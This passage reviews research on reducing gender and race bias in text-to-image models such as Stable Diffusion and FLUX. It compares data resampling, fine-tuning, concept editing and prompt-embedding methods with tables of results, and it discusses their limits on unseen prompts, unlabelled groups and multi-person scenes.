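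Averaging over prompts can also hide bias. A model that draws only male doctors and only female nurses looks balanced on average, which is why Google warns against test sets with as many feminine stereotypes as masculine ones. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 53% men overall on occupations from Shen's test set. But its gender gap of 0.67 means that a typical occupation had about five people of one gender for each person of the other.

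### Rebalancing the data

Developers could balance the training images, but Kuchlous and colleagues showed that a biased text encoder can still skew the model. Including equal numbers of men and women also doesn't remove other differences between their images. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) studied these differences in models that recognise objects and write captions.

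The usual remedy is resampling: repeating or dropping photographs until each labelled object appears equally often with men and women. But even when dogs, pizzas and couches are each balanced, the three together can still appear mostly with men. Resampling also can't balance differences that aren't labelled, such as an image's colours or the distance between a person and an object. Hirota and colleagues instead masked the people in each photograph and used an image generator to paint a man or a woman in the same place. They made 30 versions for each gender and kept the one that best preserved the objects and colours and matched the prompt.

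To test the result, they hid the people in new photographs and had the trained models guess the missing person's gender. A model that had learned nothing from the surroundings would guess each gender equally often. These are the results for one of the object-recognition models:

| Training photographs | Ratio of the more common guess to the other | Object recognition score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.3 | 66.4 |
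| Some repeated | 3.8 | 62.6 |
| Some dropped | 2.0 | 58.3 |
| Original plus repainted | 4.6 | 66.9 |
| Repainted only | 1.1 | 66.0 |

Repainting nearly removed the link between gender and surroundings with little loss of accuracy, but only when the repainted images replaced the originals. An image generator trained this way might also stop pairing women with particular objects, though the study did not train one. Retraining a large generator is expensive, and its effects are hard to predict. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) note in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* that removing toxic training data can introduce new biases. Most debiasing research therefore starts from an already trained model.

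### Fine-tuning and editing a finished model

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, mainly by adjusting its text encoder. In each round, the model generates a batch of images, a classifier labels the faces, and the program finds the smallest set of changes that would bring the batch to the target distribution. Training then pushes the selected faces towards their new group and penalises changes to the rest of the picture. The researchers trained the model on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The table gives the average difference in share between pairs of groups.

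| Version | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Trained to balance gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Trained to balance race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Trained to balance both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

These are large improvements. With 60 images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.10 on gender by chance. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, stayed at 0.39 throughout.

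Fine-tuning the network that draws the image instead of the text encoder could worsen skin texture. The model also became better at drawing faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and a person would assign to the other, so part of the measured balance could be false. Training on occupations, sports and other descriptions together seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features. The StayFair experiments showed that debiased versions of this model can also drift when users change the guidance scale.

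Gandikota's method needs no fine-tuning. It rewrites the matrices in the cross-attention layers, which pass the prompt's words to the image network. For a concept c, such as "doctor", and groups a₁ to aₚ, the edited matrix should give this output:

v* = W_old · (c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₚaₚ)

W_old is the original matrix, and each α sets how far to push "doctor" towards a group. The program generates test images, adjusts the α values, and repeats until every group is within five percentage points of its desired share. It then protects that occupation from later edits. A formula gives the new matrix directly, so each edit takes less than a minute.

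Gandikota and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones by a wide margin, but later comparisons were much less favourable. Shen's team found that it reduced the average gender gap only from 0.67 to 0.59. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, found a slight increase on Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.85 to 0.90. The method corrects a list of named concepts, so a test with other occupations or wordings could easily miss the benefit.

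### Changing the prompt's embedding

Newer methods leave the model alone and change the numbers that represent the prompt. The simplest is in Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*. It works as follows:

1. Choose ten occupations. Encode each one twice, once as a neutral prompt and once with an attribute added, such as "female".
2. Subtract the neutral embedding from the explicit one, average the ten differences, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction for "female" that does not depend on any one occupation.
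3. Do the same for two genders, four races and their eight combinations, and store the 14 directions.
4. When a user enters a neutral prompt, draw a group at random from the target distribution and add its direction to the prompt's embedding.
5. Generate the image from the new embedding.

In symbols, with E as the text encoder and A as the attribute:

v_A = (1/10) Σ [E(promptₖ with A) − E(promptₖ)]

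e_new = E(user's prompt) + α · v_A / ‖v_A‖

In the main test, the researchers set the strength α to 1.25 and made 100 images for each of four occupations. They call all four unseen, but mechanics are also on their list of ten occupations for calculating the directions. Their diversity score is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all groups are equally common. To check that the images still showed the right job, they asked three vision-language models whether the person was, for example, a mechanic, and averaged the probability of "yes". Each cell gives the score before and after applying the directions that combine gender and race.

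| Model and occupation | Gender diversity | Race diversity | Match to occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev, firefighter | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| FLUX.1 dev, mechanic | 0.08 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.60 |
| FLUX.1 dev, flight attendant | 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.18 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| FLUX.1 dev, nurse | 0.00 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, firefighter | 0.10 → 0.99 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
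| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, mechanic | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, flight attendant | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.94 | 0.67 → 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, nurse | 0.00 → 0.85 | 0.16 → 0.98 | 0.62 → 0.61 |

The results are impressive for such a simple method, but it works less well on jobs that the models draw as female. A gender score of 0.68 still means an 82–18 split, and 0.53 means 88–12. A single strength may not suit every job. In a separate test, "carpenter" changed to a woman at a strength of about 0.75, while "nurse" changed to a man only at about 1.5. Raising the strength for every job works only up to a point, because above about 3 the pictures stopped looking like the occupation.

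*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) removes group information instead of adding it. The method uses labelled prompts such as "a lady playing computer" to learn which directions in the embedding separate the groups, then projects new prompts onto a space that suppresses those directions and keeps as much of the remaining variation as possible. Projection alone gave overly neutral faces, so the method also adds a random shift along the group directions. For example, a male firefighter was clean-shaven with projection alone but had a beard with the full method. The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 occupations. Their fairness score runs from 0 for a single group to 1 for equal shares. The last two columns come from the gender test.

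| Method | Gender fairness | Race fairness | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Group named in each prompt | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.766 | 0.586 |

With two genders, this score is twice the smaller group's share, so the less common gender rose from about 8% of images to 28%. The scores somewhat understate the progress because each prompt had only 12 images. With so few, even a generator that chose gender by coin toss would average about 0.77 rather than 1.

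Naming a group in each prompt worked better than FairImagen, with higher image quality and almost the same match to the prompt. The exception was age, where naming a group raised the score only from 0.165 to 0.210, while FairImagen reached 0.412. Fu and colleagues treat naming groups as an upper bound because a person has to write the prompts, but a language model can write them, as in the system that asks users for a target.

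Kim and colleagues' method, Text Embedding Steering, corrects each image while it is being generated. It first makes a quick preview of every image in a batch, ranks the previews by how closely CLIP matches them to each group, and assigns each image a target group so that the batch is balanced. Between 10% and 50% of the way through denoising, it repeatedly estimates the finished picture, scores the estimate with CLIP, and adjusts the embedding towards the assigned group. This takes 37.3 seconds per image instead of 3.2. Because the method balances groups across a batch, it offers little to someone who wants one picture.

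For six occupations on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the gender gap fell from 0.85 to 0.26 and the race gap from 0.63 to 0.15, with almost no change in how well images matched their prompts. A measure of realism also improved, but it compares the images with photographs from FairFace, a collection balanced by race, so more varied faces would score better even if no individual picture looked more realistic.

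The researchers also compared existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 under the same conditions. One of these, from *LightFair* (2025), adjusts the text encoder.

| Method | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Fairness instruction in the prompt | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning towards a target | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Adjusted text encoder | 0.30 | 0.18 |
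| Text Embedding Steering | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The researchers' own method performed best, which is a reason for some caution, but the best and worst methods differ greatly. Shen's fine-tuned model has a gender gap of 0.38 in this comparison and 0.23 in the original paper, so its benefit seems to shrink with different wording and occupations.

### Several attributes at once

Pictures of people show gender, race and age together, and correcting the balance of one can make another worse. Shen's model produced a wider gender gap after it was trained to balance race alone. Balancing both gender and race unintentionally cut the share of people over 39 from 20.2% to 14.7%. When the researchers added a target of 25% for that age group, its share rose to 24.8% and the improvements in gender and race balance remained.

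The embedding methods have the same problem. With directions for gender only, images of firefighters in FLUX.1 dev became evenly split by gender, but their race diversity fell from 0.17 to 0.08. The remedy is to treat every combination of attributes as its own group. In a smaller test of FairImagen, this gave a gender score of 0.429, compared with 0.106 when the method removed one attribute after the other. However, each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Two genders, four races and three age bands already make 24.

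### Unseen prompts

Developers usually test a debiased model on prompts that resemble its training prompts. Plitsis and colleagues looked for prompts that bring the bias back. They had a language model write neutral descriptions of people at work. At each word, a classifier used Stable Diffusion's internal activations to estimate whether the image would show a man or a woman, and the search favoured wordings that made the chosen gender more likely. The researchers then removed prompts that revealed the gender and counted the men and women in the images. The table shows the share of men.

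| Prompts | Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Shen's fine-tuned version | Version debiased with DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard list of occupations | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Found by searching for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

Shen's fine-tuned version is balanced on the standard list, whereas the original model only appeared to be. The search still found prompts for which three-quarters of the people were men. When it looked for prompts that produce women, it reached only 42% women, so the remaining bias leans towards men. DiffLens, which adjusts the model's activations, overcorrected on the standard list.

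The 76% is close to a worst case, since the search was designed to find failures. Some of its prompts were also less neutral than intended. One described an engineer in "a red dress accessorized with a pearl", and another described a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being". The middle row is better evidence about ordinary use, and for race its result is more concerning than the search's. Fine-tuning had reduced the white share to 28% on the standard list, close to the 25% target for each of four categories. On prompts that a language model wrote without any search, the white share was 48%, and the Black share fell from 23% to 13%.

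The wording that shifts the gender balance of a model's output is often hard to predict. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised men's share from 65% to 95%. Few developers would put that phrase on a list of stereotypes. This is another problem for correction methods that need to know which stereotype a prompt evokes.

### Groups without a label

A method can only balance the groups that its classifier or word list contains. All the methods above that target gender use two categories. Shen's team merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one racial class because classifiers struggled to tell some groups apart. A model could fill that class entirely with white people and still get a perfect score. Sambandham and Schön left out Hispanic and Middle Eastern people because their classifier often mistook them for Indians, and Text Embedding Steering covers only white, Black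 and Asian people. Debiasing is therefore most likely to miss the groups that audits have the most trouble measuring.

*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method that aims to work without labels. The method finds clusters among images of "a photo of a person" and uses them to balance images of occupations. It beat Unified Concept Editing on three of four occupations, but the test scored only gender, so it doesn't show that the clusters help groups nobody has labelled.

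### Requests for someone in particular

Debiasing should affect only what the prompt leaves open. The main experiments above use neutral prompts, so they do not show how reliably a debiased model would draw "a woman mechanic". Embedding Arithmetic and Text Embedding Steering assign a group to each image, so without a check on the prompt, they would push half of the women mechanics towards men. FairImagen suppresses gender information in the embedding, which could weaken a gender the user asked for.

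The direct evidence is limited but mostly reassuring. In *LightFair*, images from 16 prompts by real users, including ones naming Cristiano Ronaldo and Taylor Swift, stayed almost identical after debiasing. Fu and colleagues tested the prompts "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France", which imply a man without saying so. With FairImagen, the images still showed mostly men, while naming groups in the prompt added women, much as Gemini's tuning had done to images of historical figures.

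Fu and colleagues say that FairImagen adapts to the intent of the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the link between "Pope" and men is too strong for the method to shift. If so, the method would also tend to fail on the modern jobs with the strongest stereotypes, where users may most want a change.

Debiasing can also fail in scenes with several people. Embedding Arithmetic adds one direction to the whole prompt, so "a team of doctors" could become all men in one image and all women in the next. The total counts across images would be perfectly balanced even though no team was mixed. Shen's fine-tuned model did better, with the gender gap over all faces falling from 0.43 to 0.18 in images of two people.

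### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from old models. Shen, Gandikota and Kim's teams used early versions of Stable Diffusion, while FairImagen's main results are for Stable Diffusion 3. Embedding Arithmetic's tests on FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large are the most relevant to current systems, but those models date from 2024. Embedding Arithmetic also changes only the CLIP embedding, which generators such as Qwen-Image do not use. A version of FairImagen with the text-only encoder T5 scored about the same as the CLIP version (0.572 for gender), so the general approach may work without CLIP.

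On Qwen-Image itself, FairPro modestly reduced bias, and steering made images less stereotypical but also less faithful to the prompt. Outsiders cannot edit the weights or embeddings of closed models such as GPT Image 2. They can only change the prompt, so naming groups in the prompt, which has produced good results, is more useful in practice than any of the embedding methods.

### Stereotypes within a balanced group

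A model could draw equal numbers of men and women as engineers and still give the women brighter clothes and a smile. Some debiasing methods might add such differences. Embedding Arithmetic calculates its "female" direction from prompts that name women, so applying it could also add whatever else the model associates with those prompts. Shen's fine-tuning may be less likely to do this, because it penalises changes outside the face.

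Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring both, since they report the balance between groups and the difference in how well each group's images match the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their method cut the gender gap in numbers from 0.73 to 0.09 but barely changed the difference in match, which went from 1.90 to 1.88. Adding a fairness instruction to the prompt made the numbers more even but raised the difference in match to 2.63. The adjusted text encoder improved both, with a difference in match of 0.99. These figures varied a lot between runs, by 0.67 for the original model, so only the larger changes are informative.

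A poor match also doesn't necessarily indicate a stereotype. CLIP calculates the score, and it may itself rate a woman as a better match for "nurse". A more direct test would adapt the method Hirota's team used on photographs by hiding the people in a debiased model's images of engineers and checking whether a classifier can still guess their gender from the surrounding objects and colours.
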